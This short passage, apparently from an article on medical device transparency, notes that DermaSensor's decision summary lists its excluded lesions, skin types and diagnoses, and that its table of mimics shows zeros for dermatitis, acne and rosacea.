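DermaSensor's decision summary comes close to this standard, although the device doesn't use images. It lists the excluded lesions, the skin types and the diagnoses. A doctor who reads as far as the table of mimics will also see zeros for dermatitis, acne and rosacea.
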